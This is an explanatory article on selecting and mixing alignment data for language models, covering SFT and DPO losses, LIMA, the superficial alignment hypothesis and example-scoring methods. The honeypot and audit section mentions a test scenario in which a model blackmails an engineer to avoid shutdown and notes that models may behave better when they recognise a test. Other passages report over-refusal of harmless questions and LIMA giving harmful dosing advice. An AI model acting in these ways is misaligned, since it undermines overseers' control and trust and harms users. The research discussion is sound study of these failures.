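# Choosing and mixing data to align pretrained language models

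## How a pretrained model is turned into an assistant

Developers pretrain a large language model by feeding a neural network trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), mostly from the internet, and adjusting it until it predicts each next token well. The resulting base model has a great deal of knowledge and skill but is an unreliable assistant, so developers train it further on other kinds of data, such as instructions with answers, pairs of responses with the better one marked, and tasks whose solutions a program can check. Much of this later training is for alignment, which here means getting the model to act as its users and developers intend. By a common working definition, an aligned model is helpful, honest and harmless.

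There is far more such data than any one training run needs. Public collections hold millions of instructions, and existing models can generate more at little cost. Researchers therefore study which examples to keep and in what proportions to combine them. Some methods select the best examples and others select the widest range, and these two aims can conflict. The most important question for safety is whether behaviour that a model learns from a limited set of examples will hold in situations that no example covered.

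### What a base model does with a question

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives examples of output from GPT-3, OpenAI's base model at the time. When asked what purpose a list named C has in a short piece of code, GPT-3 returns four multiple-choice options, lettered A to D. It responds to a request in French for a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece with three more requests for stories.

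These responses are sensible continuations of a web page, where a question about code often begins a quiz and one writing prompt often follows another. The researchers chose the prompts to illustrate this behavior, and GPT-3 does answer the code question about half the time, so it has the ability but doesn't use it reliably. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes the later training as "unlocking" what the base model could already do, since that training took less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining.

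### Supervised fine-tuning

The first stage is usually supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model on pairs of instructions and responses to make each response more probable given its instruction. For example, an instruction might be to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old. A suitable response begins "People went to the Moon, and they took pictures of what they saw" and adds that they sent the pictures back for everyone to see. Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) reproduces this response from OpenAI's fine-tuned model InstructGPT.

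Training on a set of such examples means lowering this quantity, the SFT loss:

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\;\sum_{j=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_j \mid x,\, y_{<j})$$

D is the dataset, x is an instruction and y is its response. The response has |y| tokens; y_j is the j-th token and y_{<j} is all the tokens before it. θ is the model's adjustable weights, and π_θ(…) is the probability the model gives to the next token of the response. A token given a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, while one given 0.01 adds about 4.6. The model takes the instruction as input, but only the response tokens count toward the loss, as Qin, Yang and colleagues (2024) explain in their survey of data selection, *Unleashing the Power of Data Tsunami*.

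The formula doesn't account for whether a response is true or safe. Training pushes the model towards whatever the responses contain, including their length, tone and mistakes, so only the choice of examples can steer it towards true and safe responses. In this form of the loss, a response of 800 tokens also contributes ten times as many terms as one of 80.

### Preference training

People often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one. A preference pair records such a judgment as one prompt with two responses, the better marked "chosen" and the worse "rejected". If the prompt asks for an explanation of the Moon landing for a six-year-old, the chosen response could be the one about people taking pictures. The rejected one could be a lecture on gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, which Jan Leike, then head of alignment at OpenAI, told Axios GPT-3 might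 produce. Every sentence of that lecture could be correct, but the pair records that it suits a six-year-old less well than the chosen response.

To learn from such pairs, researchers need an assumption about how judgments arise. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every response a hidden score, or reward, and makes the probability of a preference depend on the scores:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

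The left side is the probability that a rater prefers response y₁ to y₂ for prompt x, and r(x,y) is the reward of response y. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. The result depends only on the difference between the two rewards. If they are equal, the probability is 50%. It rises to 73% if the reward of y₁ is one point higher and 88% if it is two points higher.

The older route, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses this assumption to train a separate reward model, which scores responses as raters would. It then trains the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to drop the reward model. They began from the known solution of the RLHF problem: the best model takes the starting model's probability for each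 response, multiplies it by an exponential of the reward, and rescales. Read backwards, that equation expresses the reward through the two models' probabilities, plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. The Bradley-Terry model subtracts one response's reward from the other's, so the prompt term cancels. What remains is a loss that needs only pairs, the method's namesake (DPO):

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(h(y_w) - h(y_l))\big)\Big], \qquad h(y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

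𝔼 is the average over the pairs in the dataset D, where y_w is the chosen response and y_l is the rejected one. π_θ is the model being trained, and π_ref is the reference, a frozen copy normally taken at the end of SFT. h(y) measures how much training has changed the probability of a whole response y, and is positive for a rise and negative for a fall. β serves the same purpose as the penalty in RLHF, and a larger β keeps the model closer to the reference.

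At the start of training, the two models are identical, so h is zero for both responses and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to about 0.63 when β is 0.1. The loss can also fall while both responses become less likely, as long as the rejected one's probability falls by a larger factor. Pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order change it most. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) shows how the model that minimises the loss depends on the distributions of chosen and rejected responses.

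### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the dataset supplies prompts, and the model being trained writes the responses. These responses are called on-policy data because they are sampled from the model itself. A scorer rates them, and training makes the highly rated ones more likely.

In RLHF, a reward model scores the responses. Many current recipes instead use verifiable rewards, where a program checks the responses. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki et al., 2026) describes a fully open Swiss pipeline with about 349,000 prompts for this stage. Its software compares mathematical answers with known solutions, runs code against test cases, and checks whether responses obey explicit constraints in the prompt. The pipeline also uses a hybrid method called online DPO. For each prompt, the smaller Apertus model generates 12 responses, a judge model scores them, and the best and worst become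 a new preference pair.

### Where someone chooses data

The first step is to choose the prompts. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues took them mainly from requests that customers had typed into OpenAI's test page, with at most 200 from any one user, and added some that their contractors wrote. This gave them about 13,000 training prompts for SFT, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning.

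People or other language models can write the responses. OpenAI's team of about 40 contractors wrote the InstructGPT answers by hand. For Apertus 1.5, other language models wrote many of the answers, and the team decided what some of them should contain based on what its own model could do. An auxiliary model attempted selected prompts with checkable answers eight times each. If every attempt failed, the team added a verified chain of reasoning to the example. Otherwise, the example went in without written-out reasoning.

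Building preference pairs requires a rule for choosing which responses to pair. Xu and colleagues collected responses from 24 models of very different sizes, had a judge model score them, and used the highest-scoring response as the chosen one and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one. This rule makes the quality gap, the difference in quality between the chosen and rejected responses, as wide as the candidates allow.

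Mathematics and reasoning make up 26% of the text examples in the Apertus SFT data, multilingual conversation another 26%, and code and tool use 20%. The only source that the team lists as safety data supplies 13,765 of 3.7 million examples, or about 0.4%.

The order of the training stages isn't settled. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) trained *Olmo 3*, a fully open model family, with supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimization (DPO), then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The Apertus team put reinforcement learning before DPO. Some developers also add document training before any of these stages, using ordinary-looking texts about how AI systems behave.

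### Quality, diversity and mixture

The data pool is the set of candidates developers choose from, and the budget is the number of examples or tokens they may take.

Quality is a property of a single example. Qin and colleagues count an example as good when its instruction is clear and explicit and its response is correct, coherent and relevant. Nothing measures this directly, so studies use proxies, such as a judge model's score from one to five. Two proxies can rank the same examples differently, so "high quality" means little unless the reader knows which measure was used.

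Diversity is how widely a set of examples covers different prompts, tasks or settings, by some stated measure, so a single example has none. It can conflict with quality because a rule that takes the highest-scoring examples selects each one on its own score. If the pool holds fifty near-copies of an excellent algebra problem, the rule will take all fifty before a slightly weaker example on a subject that nothing else covers.

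A training run's mixture is the share of training that comes from each source or kind of data. Developers can make many mixtures from the same pool by repeating some sources and using only part of others. The shares also depend on the unit of counting. When the Apertus team fine-tuned its smaller model on text, images and audio together, text made up 13.6% of the sequences but only 7.8% of the tokens.

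A prompt or situation is out of distribution to the extent that it differs from the training examples in topic, format or setting. Ouyang and colleagues tested InstructGPT on prompts from customers who had contributed nothing to training. This was a small shift from the training data, since new customers tend to ask for similar things. Requests in languages other than English were a larger shift, as over 96% of the training data was English. Putting a model trained on short conversations in charge of a company's email account would be a larger shift still.

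### Benchmarks and model judges

The simplest measure is benchmark accuracy, the share of a fixed set of questions that a model answers correctly. It is easy to run and repeat. Its best-known weakness is contamination, where test questions turn up in the training data. Xu and colleagues searched their fine-tuning data for overlap with 595 benchmarks. In one multilingual source, they estimated that 71% of the 9,114 flagged examples were genuine translations of test items. Benchmarks also favour tasks with short, checkable answers, but classification and question answering made up about 18% of InstructGPT customers' prompts, compared with about 57% for open-ended writing and brainstorming.

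To evaluate responses to open-ended requests, many studies report a win rate from AlpacaEval. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) explains that the tested model and a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, each respond to the same 805 instructions. A judge, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, gives the probability that the tested model's response is better, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities. A model that performs as well as the baseline scores 50%.

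The judge favors long responses. Telling the baseline model to be concise lowered its win rate to 22.9%, while telling it to give as much detail as possible raised it to 64.3%. The correction is a regression that predicts the judge's preferences from which model wrote the response, the difference in length between the two responses, and the difficulty of the instruction. Setting the length term to zero estimates the win rate at equal length. With this correction, the same two prompts produced win rates of 41.9% and 51.6%, and the ranking of models came closer to that of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous models.

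Controlling win rates for response length reduces length bias considerably but does not eliminate it. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that changing only the length instructions could still move one model's length-controlled win rate from 23% to 29%. A gain of a few points is therefore weak evidence of improvement when response lengths differ. Similarly, if similar models select the training data and judge the results, part of any gain may reflect biases they share.

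### Honeypots and automated audits

Testing for safe conduct requires other methods, such as honeypot evaluations, which stage scenarios that give the model an opportunity and a motive to misbehave. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) refers to a well-known kind, a fictional dilemma in which a model can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Such scenarios reveal behaviour that ordinary questions do not. But each one covers only a single situation, and a model that recognises it as a test may behave better than it would in a real situation.

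Automated alignment audits test a wider range of situations. In Petri, an open-source tool from Claude's developer Anthropic, a researcher writes a short seed instruction describing what to test. An auditor model then talks with the target model over many turns, inventing tools and their outputs. It can also return to an earlier point in the conversation and try a different approach. A judge model then scores the transcript. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

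Petri audits can also look staged. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, measured how often Petri transcripts were judged more realistic than transcripts of real use. In one family of coding audits, the rate was 4.6%, and it rose to 32.8% when the auditor had real system prompts, tools and codebases to work with. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, instead had the auditor pick up real coding sessions midway, and their judge rated the continuations about as realistic as the original sessions. Even realistic audits may use seeds that miss the failures that matter, and Anthropic itself calls evaluations like Petri only proxies for real-world misalignment.

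### Helpfulness and safe conduct

AlpacaEval and standard benchmarks of mathematics, code and knowledge measure helpfulness, meaning whether the model does what the user asked and does it well. Honeypots and audits measure conduct, including what the model does when a request is harmful or when nobody seems to be watching. Many studies of data selection report only helpfulness. Those results do not establish good conduct, because a model that gets better at following instructions may also follow dangerous ones, a risk OpenAI acknowledged when it released InstructGPT.

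The data can also blur the line between helpfulness and harmlessness. Ouyang and colleagues told their labelers to prioritize helpfulness to the user when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. In Apertus 1.5, the judge used for the fixed preference pairs scored truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following, while the judge used for online DPO scored only helpfulness. The team handled harm mainly through other data. A model that refuses every request will pass any safety test that counts only harmful answers, so a fair test also includes harmless requests that sound dangerous and counts refusals of those as failures.

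## How much a small set of good examples can do

In 2023, most developers assumed that a good assistant needed a great many examples, and the leading companies also used preference training. In *LIMA* ("Less Is More for Alignment"), Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested how well a model could perform with 1,000 carefully chosen examples and no preference training. The model did well enough that researchers still cite the experiment as evidence that a few good examples can replace a large collection.

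### The LIMA experiment

Zhou and colleagues wanted varied prompts, all answered in the consistent style of a helpful assistant. They took 400 examples from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, half on science and technology and half on subjects such as cooking and travel. Another 200 came from wikiHow articles, and 150 were stories and poems that Reddit users had written in response to prompts. The researchers wrote 200 more themselves and took the last 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. The 1,000 examples came to about 750,000 tokens.

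The team used simple rules for much of the selection. For Stack Exchange, they took highly rated questions whose top answer had a score of at least 10. They discarded answers that were very short or very long, used the first person, or referred to other answers. They also sampled fairly evenly across the sites so that programming, the most popular subject, did not dominate.

The team then fine-tuned LLaMA 65B, Meta's 65-billion-parameter base model, and called the result LIMA. Developers often decide when to stop training by checking how well the model predicts text it has not trained on. Here that check was misleading, because LIMA's responses kept improving while its predictions of unseen Stack Exchange answers got worse. The team instead chose the final version by hand, using 50 prompts they had set aside.

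In the main test, crowd workers compared LIMA's responses to 300 prompts with those of other models. For each pair, they could pick one response as significantly better or say that neither was. They preferred LIMA's response or called it a tie in 43% of cases against GPT-4, 46% against Anthropic's Claude, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback.

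These percentages combine wins and ties. A critical 2023 forum post, *MetaAI: less is less for alignment*, reports them separately. LIMA beat GPT-4 in 18% of comparisons, tied in 25% and lost in 57%, so it was clearly the weaker model, although a commenter replied that GPT-4 was the best model available and a very demanding comparison. The result against Alpaca 65B is more informative about data, because Alpaca started from the same base model and was trained on 52,000 examples. LIMA won 53% of those comparisons and lost 26%.

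The post's author also complained that the team had run no standard benchmarks and had written most of the test prompts themselves. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that, although separate groups wrote the training and test prompts, the groups had been in contact and shared some assumptions about what to ask. On 20 prompts with no closely related example in the training data, such as a request for a stand-up routine, 80% of LIMA's responses met the prompt's requirements, compared with 88% in a general sample of 50. LIMA therefore seemed to handle unfamiliar tasks, at least in this small test.

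### Diversity, quality and quantity

To find out why so few examples were enough, Zhou and colleagues ran smaller experiments on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. Most of the training sets had 2,000 examples, since training on fewer was less stable with a model this size. GPT-3.5 rated the helpfulness of each model's responses on a scale from 1 to 6.

The team first compared Stack Exchange, where the prompts are varied, with wikiHow, where every prompt asks how to do something. Both sources had good answers, but the model trained on Stack Exchange scored significantly higher. The team then compared models trained on filtered and unfiltered Stack Exchange answers, and found that filtering raised the average rating by about 0.5 points. Increasing the number of filtered Stack Exchange examples up to 16-fold did not improve the ratings.

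The LIMA paper warns that the two sources may differ in more than diversity. Length may be one such difference, since wikiHow answers in the main LIMA set averaged 1,811 tokens and Stack Exchange answers about 525. The filtering experiment has a similar problem. The filter removed both low-scoring answers and answers in an unsuitable style, so the half-point gain can't be credited to accuracy alone. GPT-3.5's instructions also rewarded style by reserving the top rating for responses that used headings, bullet points or numbered lists. Later work uses more specific measures of quality. The flat ratings show that more data from one source did not improve helpfulness as GPT-3.5 judged it, but a test of mathematics or code might have given a different result.

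### What a few extra examples changed

Each of LIMA's original examples had one prompt and one response. In six of 10 live conversations, the model stopped following the user's requests within three turns. Zhou and colleagues then added 30 multi-turn dialogues and trained again from the base model. The share of excellent responses rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46.

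An even smaller addition helped with formatting. LIMA had trouble when a prompt specified the parts an answer should contain. After training with six more examples of structured writing, such as a product page with named sections, it could write a marketing plan with all the requested headings, although no training example was a marketing plan. The evidence is only a few sample outputs, but it fits the dialogue result. In both cases the base model probably had most of the skill already, and the examples trained it to use that skill at the right time.

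The results for safety were much weaker. Thirteen of the 1,000 training prompts were toxic or malicious to some degree, and the researchers wrote answers that refused all or part of the request and explained why. LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. It refused to give out a celebrity's address, but when asked what to slip into the food of a neighbour's barking dog so that it would "look natural", it recommended an antihistamine and gave dosing guidelines.

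The test included only 10 malicious prompts, so the true rate of safe responses is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 26% to 88%. The team didn't report the same test for a version trained without the 13 examples, so readers can't tell how much those examples contributed. The forum post points out that the team also didn't give the 30 prompts to the other models.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

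Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis to explain their results. Under this hypothesis, a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and alignment teaches it which formats to use with people. If so, a rather small set of examples should be enough for alignment.

Other experiments soon supported parts of this. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) compared base models with their aligned versions and found that both ranked the same next token first at most positions. Its method, URIAL, puts a fixed prompt with a few example answers before every request, without changing the model's weights. This closed much of the gap between the base and aligned models.

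The amount of fine-tuning data a model needs depends on the skill. Dong, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *How Abilities in Large Language Models are Affected by Supervised Fine-tuning Data*, trained LLaMA models of several sizes on increasing amounts of chat, mathematics and code data. General chat ability appeared with about 1,000 examples and improved slowly after that. Mathematical ability kept improving as the data grew, and so did coding ability in the largest model.

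A recent multilingual test also favours small sets. In *M-DaQ*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on versions of the Alpaca data. Compared with training on 1,000 selected examples, the average win rate over eight languages was 10.1% lower with 10,000 selected examples and 6.2% lower with the full 52,000. Simple diminishing returns would not explain why the full, unfiltered set did better than the selected 10,000. The effect of size also varied by language, and win rates were the only measure.

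A small set of examples can sometimes improve even difficult reasoning. *LIMO* (2025) reports 57.1% accuracy on AIME, a demanding mathematics competition, after fine-tuning a model on 817 examples with detailed reasoning. The paper attributes this result to the large amount of mathematics already in the model's pretraining data.

### General examples against task-specific ones

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) tested the hypothesis directly in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* by holding the number of examples fixed and changing their content. They fine-tuned one copy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model on LIMA's 1,000 examples and other copies each on 1,000 examples of a particular task. On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math word problems, the LIMA-trained model got 14.7% right and the model trained on mathematics got 46.5%. On questions that require combining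 several facts, the corresponding scores were 21% and 36%.

On the mathematics problems, GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the LIMA-trained model's responses in 84.4% of cases and the other model's in only 0.24%, even though the other model solved three times as many problems. The judge apparently favored chatbot-style answers even when they were wrong. This is a serious problem for the original evidence of LIMA's success, which rested on preferences of this kind. On the questions that combined several facts, however, the judge did prefer the more accurate model.

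Raghavendra and colleagues also looked at which mistakes disappeared as they added data. About 100 examples were enough to fix most errors of format, while errors of reasoning kept falling as the training set grew. Across their tasks, accuracy P rose with the number of examples D roughly according to a power law:

$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

Here b is a constant fitted to each model and task. If b were 4, doubling the accuracy would take 16 times as many examples. Each new example raises accuracy by less than the one before, but the curve never levels off completely.

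These results refute the claim that post-training (all training after pretraining) only changes style. They are weaker evidence against the claim that a small set can do a lot, because a thousand mathematics examples, still a small set, gave three times the score that a thousand general ones did.

*Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, a 2025 article in the AI newsletter Interconnects, takes roughly this middle position. It describes post-training as drawing out useful behaviour latent in the base model, but rejects the word "superficial" because the gains in reasoning are large. It also gives about 1 million prompts as a rough industry norm for instruction tuning. The Apertus fine-tuning data has 3.7 million examples, well above even that norm.

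### Measuring the hypothesis in bits

Part of the disagreement comes from the wording, because "knowledge", "capabilities" and "formats" have no exact meaning in the original hypothesis. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced these words with a quantity that researchers can estimate. The complexity of a task is the length of the shortest computer program that reaches a given score on it. If the program may use a model, the definition becomes:

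$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\,\{\,\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\,\}$$

T is the task and δ is the target score. P_θ is a program P with access to the model's weights θ, and len(P) is the length of P in bits. The score is an average over the task's possible inputs.

A program that solves grade-school math word problems without a pretrained model would have to interpret English, plan the steps and do the arithmetic, so it would presumably be very long. With a pretrained model, the program might need only a prompt containing a couple of worked examples. In this form, the hypothesis is that many useful tasks are complex on their own but become simple given a pretrained model.

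Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program exactly, but any program that reaches the target gives an upper limit on it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues therefore built many programs and kept the best for each length. Some contained a prompt, some contained examples for fine-tuning the model, and others contained a small set of additional weights. The programs used the model's own predictions to compress text, so text to which the model assigns high probability takes up very little space.

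On their own, the pretrained models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2%. One of about 151 kilobytes, the size of a single image, raised it to 78.4%, and much longer programs hardly improved on that.

The team also compared models before and after post-training. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the best GSM8K score was 1.1% with random weights and 67.6% after pretraining. Reaching 67.6% took a program of about 5 million bits (625 kilobytes). After post-training, lengthening the program beyond about 10,000 bits had almost no effect on the score. The pretrained version of SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, reached its best score of 58.4% only with a program of about 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of the model itself. Post-training raised the best score to 82.8%, and very short programs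 were again enough to reach it.

Post-training thus makes it easy to reach a good score that pretraining already made possible. Some of the change may simply come from training material for the same benchmarks, which was included in both models' post-training data. Post-training also used 37.5 billion tokens for SmolLM3 and 45 billion for the Olmo 3 family, at least 50,000 times as many as LIMA.

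Under the new definition, the steady gains from more data that Raghavendra and colleagues reported don't contradict the hypothesis, because a short program can reach a good score even if a better score requires a longer one. Vergara-Browne and colleagues' version is more precise than the original, but it is also harder to prove wrong because they decline to say how short a program must be, or how high its score, for adaptation to count as superficial.

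Evidence from inside the models is also mixed. *Represented but misread* (2026) describes swapping internal states between versions of a model from before and after post-training. From the middle of the network onward, swapping the states that represent a text did not change the model's judgment about it, which suggests that post-training leaves the representation of the text largely intact. But post-training did change how the model used that representation to answer a question, including through weights in the early layers, so it affected more than output format.

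A modest version of the hypothesis still holds. Pretraining supplies most of what a model needs for many tasks, and a small amount of well-chosen information can bring much of it out. The stronger version, in which alignment teaches only format and about 1,000 examples are enough, does not fit the evidence on reasoning.

Even the modest version of the claim needs care with recent models, because developers increasingly add instruction data before fine-tuning, as *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) documents. A model that learns quickly from 1,000 examples may already have been trained on many thousands of similar ones. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reduced this problem by running most of their experiments on versions saved at the end of the first stage of pretraining.

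### Why safe conduct may need more

The bit counts are weak evidence of how much data a model needs to learn safe conduct. The tasks covered mathematics, translation and instruction following, but not safety. The score is also an average, so rare failures can have little effect on it. If one request in 1,000 offers a chance to do serious harm, a model that takes every such chance can still score 99.9%.

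Program length is also different from the amount of data needed to find the program. Vergara-Browne and colleagues count only the finished program. For mathematics, they trained some of the additional weights on 395,000 examples, none of which count towards the length. Safe behaviour could likewise have a short description that takes a great deal of data to find.

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, provide a more direct test. They gave several versions of Meta's Llama 2 a set of harmful questions called AdvBench, along with the GSM8K problems. One version had a new output layer, the last step before the model chooses a token, trained to imitate Meta's fully aligned chat model. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter model:

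| Version of Llama 2 7B | Harmful answers on AdvBench | Correct on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 66% | 3.7% |
| Fine-tuned on LIMA data | 84% | 5.8% |
| Base model with URIAL prompt | 7% | 4.9% |
| Base model with new output layer | 0% | 14.0% |
| Meta's chat model | 0% | 23.0% |

Fine-tuning on the LIMA data made the model more harmful, probably because it became better at answering whatever it was asked. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) describes this danger for instruction tuning in general. The URIAL prompt was a far smaller intervention and nearly eliminated harmful answers, so the content of a small set matters more here than its size.

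The new output layer eliminated harmful answers, and Chen and colleagues conclude that much of safety alignment is superficial. But the layer learned by copying a chat model that had already been through Meta's full alignment process. The result is therefore about how simply a model can store refusals that have already been trained, and it doesn't show that a few examples could have produced the same behaviour from scratch.

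Refusing openly harmful questions is also unusually easy to learn. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) found that two aligned models gave much more uniform responses to harmful instructions than to ordinary ones, often a fixed apology followed by a statement that they couldn't help. The paper suggests that such a narrow behaviour is easy to train and to overwrite with later fine-tuning. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) likewise found that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a response, which can make a model look safe in ordinary tests.

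Adding more refusals does not reliably help. Bianchi and colleagues mixed between 100 and 2,000 safety examples into 20,000 general instructions. A few hundred made the models substantially safer, but too many led them to refuse harmless questions such as how to kill weeds. In *DataRx* (2026), a small number of safety examples also sharply reduced harmful responses, but adding more sometimes increased them again. The paper tentatively suggests that the examples covered too few kinds of risk, so the model learned those particular patterns and missed the wider boundary between safe and unsafe requests.

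A commenter on the forum post about LIMA distinguished two meanings of "99.7% aligned", and the distinction applies to all these tests. It could mean that 99.7% of a model's responses are good, so about three in every thousand are bad. Or it could mean there is a 99.7% chance that the model will always act safely, whoever is using it and however hard they try to misuse it. LIMA's 30 sensitive prompts and AdvBench both measure the share of good responses. To support the second, stronger claim, researchers would need evidence about situations that appear in neither the training examples nor the test prompts.

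## Scoring the quality of single examples

Zhou and colleagues put a lot of manual work into LIMA's 1,000 examples, and nobody could do the same for a pool of millions, so researchers score examples automatically. Some scores are ratings from another model, some are computed from the probabilities that the model being trained assigns to the answer, and the simplest are token counts.

### Ratings by a language model

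The most direct method is to ask a strong language model how good an example is. In *AlpaGasus*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT each of the 52,002 examples in the Alpaca data and asked it to rate the accuracy of the response from 0 to 5. They kept the 9,229 examples that scored at least 4.5 and fine-tuned LLaMA models on them.

Three people compared the 13-billion-parameter AlpaGasus model with one trained on all the data. On 160 prompts, AlpaGasus won 63 times, tied 64 times and lost 33 times. But on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, AlpaGasus got 46.1% right and the model trained on all the data got 47.9%. ChatGPT rated each example on its own, so the filter did nothing to keep the subjects in balance. It removed 88% of the coding examples, compared with 82% of examples overall, and the smaller AlpaGasus model showed no advantage in coding.

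The ratings are rough. ChatGPT gave them in steps of half a point, so thousands of examples shared the same score. The prompt also required the score before the explanation, so the explanation could not inform the score. And a rater that only reads the text can miss a fluently written mistake.

Raters may also favour longer responses, as AlpacaEval's judge does. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) is a multilingual benchmark for judge models. When the judges picked a winner between two responses that human annotators had marked as tied, they chose the longer one 68.7% of the time, ranging from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish. These judges compared two responses, while ChatGPT rated one at a time for AlpaGasus, so the size of the bias may differ.

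### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a particular model. It starts from the average loss per token of the answer, which is the SFT loss for one example divided by the answer's length:

$$s(y\mid x) = -\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{j=1}^{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y_j\mid x, y_{<j}), \qquad \mathrm{PPL}(y\mid x)=e^{\,s(y\mid x)}$$

An average loss of 2.3 gives a perplexity of about 10, which means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens at each step.

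It isn't obvious whether high or low perplexity is better. An answer with high perplexity may contain something worth learning, but it may also be garbled or wrong. In *From Quantity to Quality*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained models on the Alpaca examples with the highest loss, and these models did significantly worse than one trained on the full dataset.

Some methods do the opposite and keep the answers that a model scores as most natural. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) reports that, when applied to long reasoning answers, such methods selected examples averaging about 9,800 tokens and left out examples averaging about 15,400. Total length can't explain the choice, because longer answers generally had lower perplexity. The paper attributes it to the length of the reasoning steps, which is a poor indicator of whether the reasoning is correct.

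### Instruction-following difficulty

Li and colleagues argued that high loss has two possible causes. The answer may be hard to predict whatever the question, or the model may be unable to get from this question to this answer. Their instruction-following difficulty (IFD) score tries to isolate the second cause by dividing the loss on the answer given the question by the loss on the answer alone:

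$$\mathrm{IFD}(x,y) = \frac{s(y\mid x)}{s(y)}$$

Suppose one example asks for "The dog runs home" in the past tense, and the answer is "The dog ran home". Without the question, nothing indicates that the answer will be about a dog, and the model's average loss is 3.0. With the question, the model can copy every word except the verb, and the loss drops to 0.3. Now suppose a second example asks for a story about a lighthouse. The question specifies the subject but little of the plot, so the loss drops only from 2.0 to 1.8.

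| Invented example | Loss on answer alone | Loss given the question | IFD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a sentence in the past tense | 3.0 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Write a story about a lighthouse | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.9 |

A high score means the question did little to help the model predict the answer. Li and colleagues kept the examples with the highest scores below 1. A score above 1 means the question made the answer harder to predict, which suggests the two don't belong together. If the lighthouse story appeared by mistake under a question about tax, the loss might rise from 2.0 to 2.2, giving a score of 1.1.

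The real Alpaca data followed the same pattern as the invented examples. The most common instructions in the top 5% were to write or generate a story, and those in the bottom 5% were to rewrite or edit a sentence. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on the top 5%. When people compared it with the model trained on all the data, it won on 49 of 100 prompts, tied on 25 and lost on 26. But its MMLU accuracy was 36.5%, compared with 41.7% for the full-data model. AlpaGasus showed the same split between preferences and knowledge, but the split did not appear when Li and colleagues used the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2.

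The score still depends on answer length, even though it uses averages. A question helps most with the first part of an answer, because the model can then predict later tokens from earlier ones. Suppose every token has a loss of 2 without the question, and the question halves the loss on the first 20 tokens only. A 40-token answer then scores 0.75, and a 400-token answer scores 0.975. A long answer may therefore seem more difficult partly because of its length.

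### Response ratio

The response ratio is the number of tokens in the answer divided by the number in the prompt. It is high when the prompt asks for a positive restaurant review and the answer is a full review, and very low when the prompt is a long review and the answer is the single word "positive".

*"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning* (Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano, 2026) compared this ratio with three other scores. The first was the total length of the example. The second, alignment, was the similarity in meaning between prompt and answer, as measured by a small language model. The third, semantic density, was higher for answers with rarer words.

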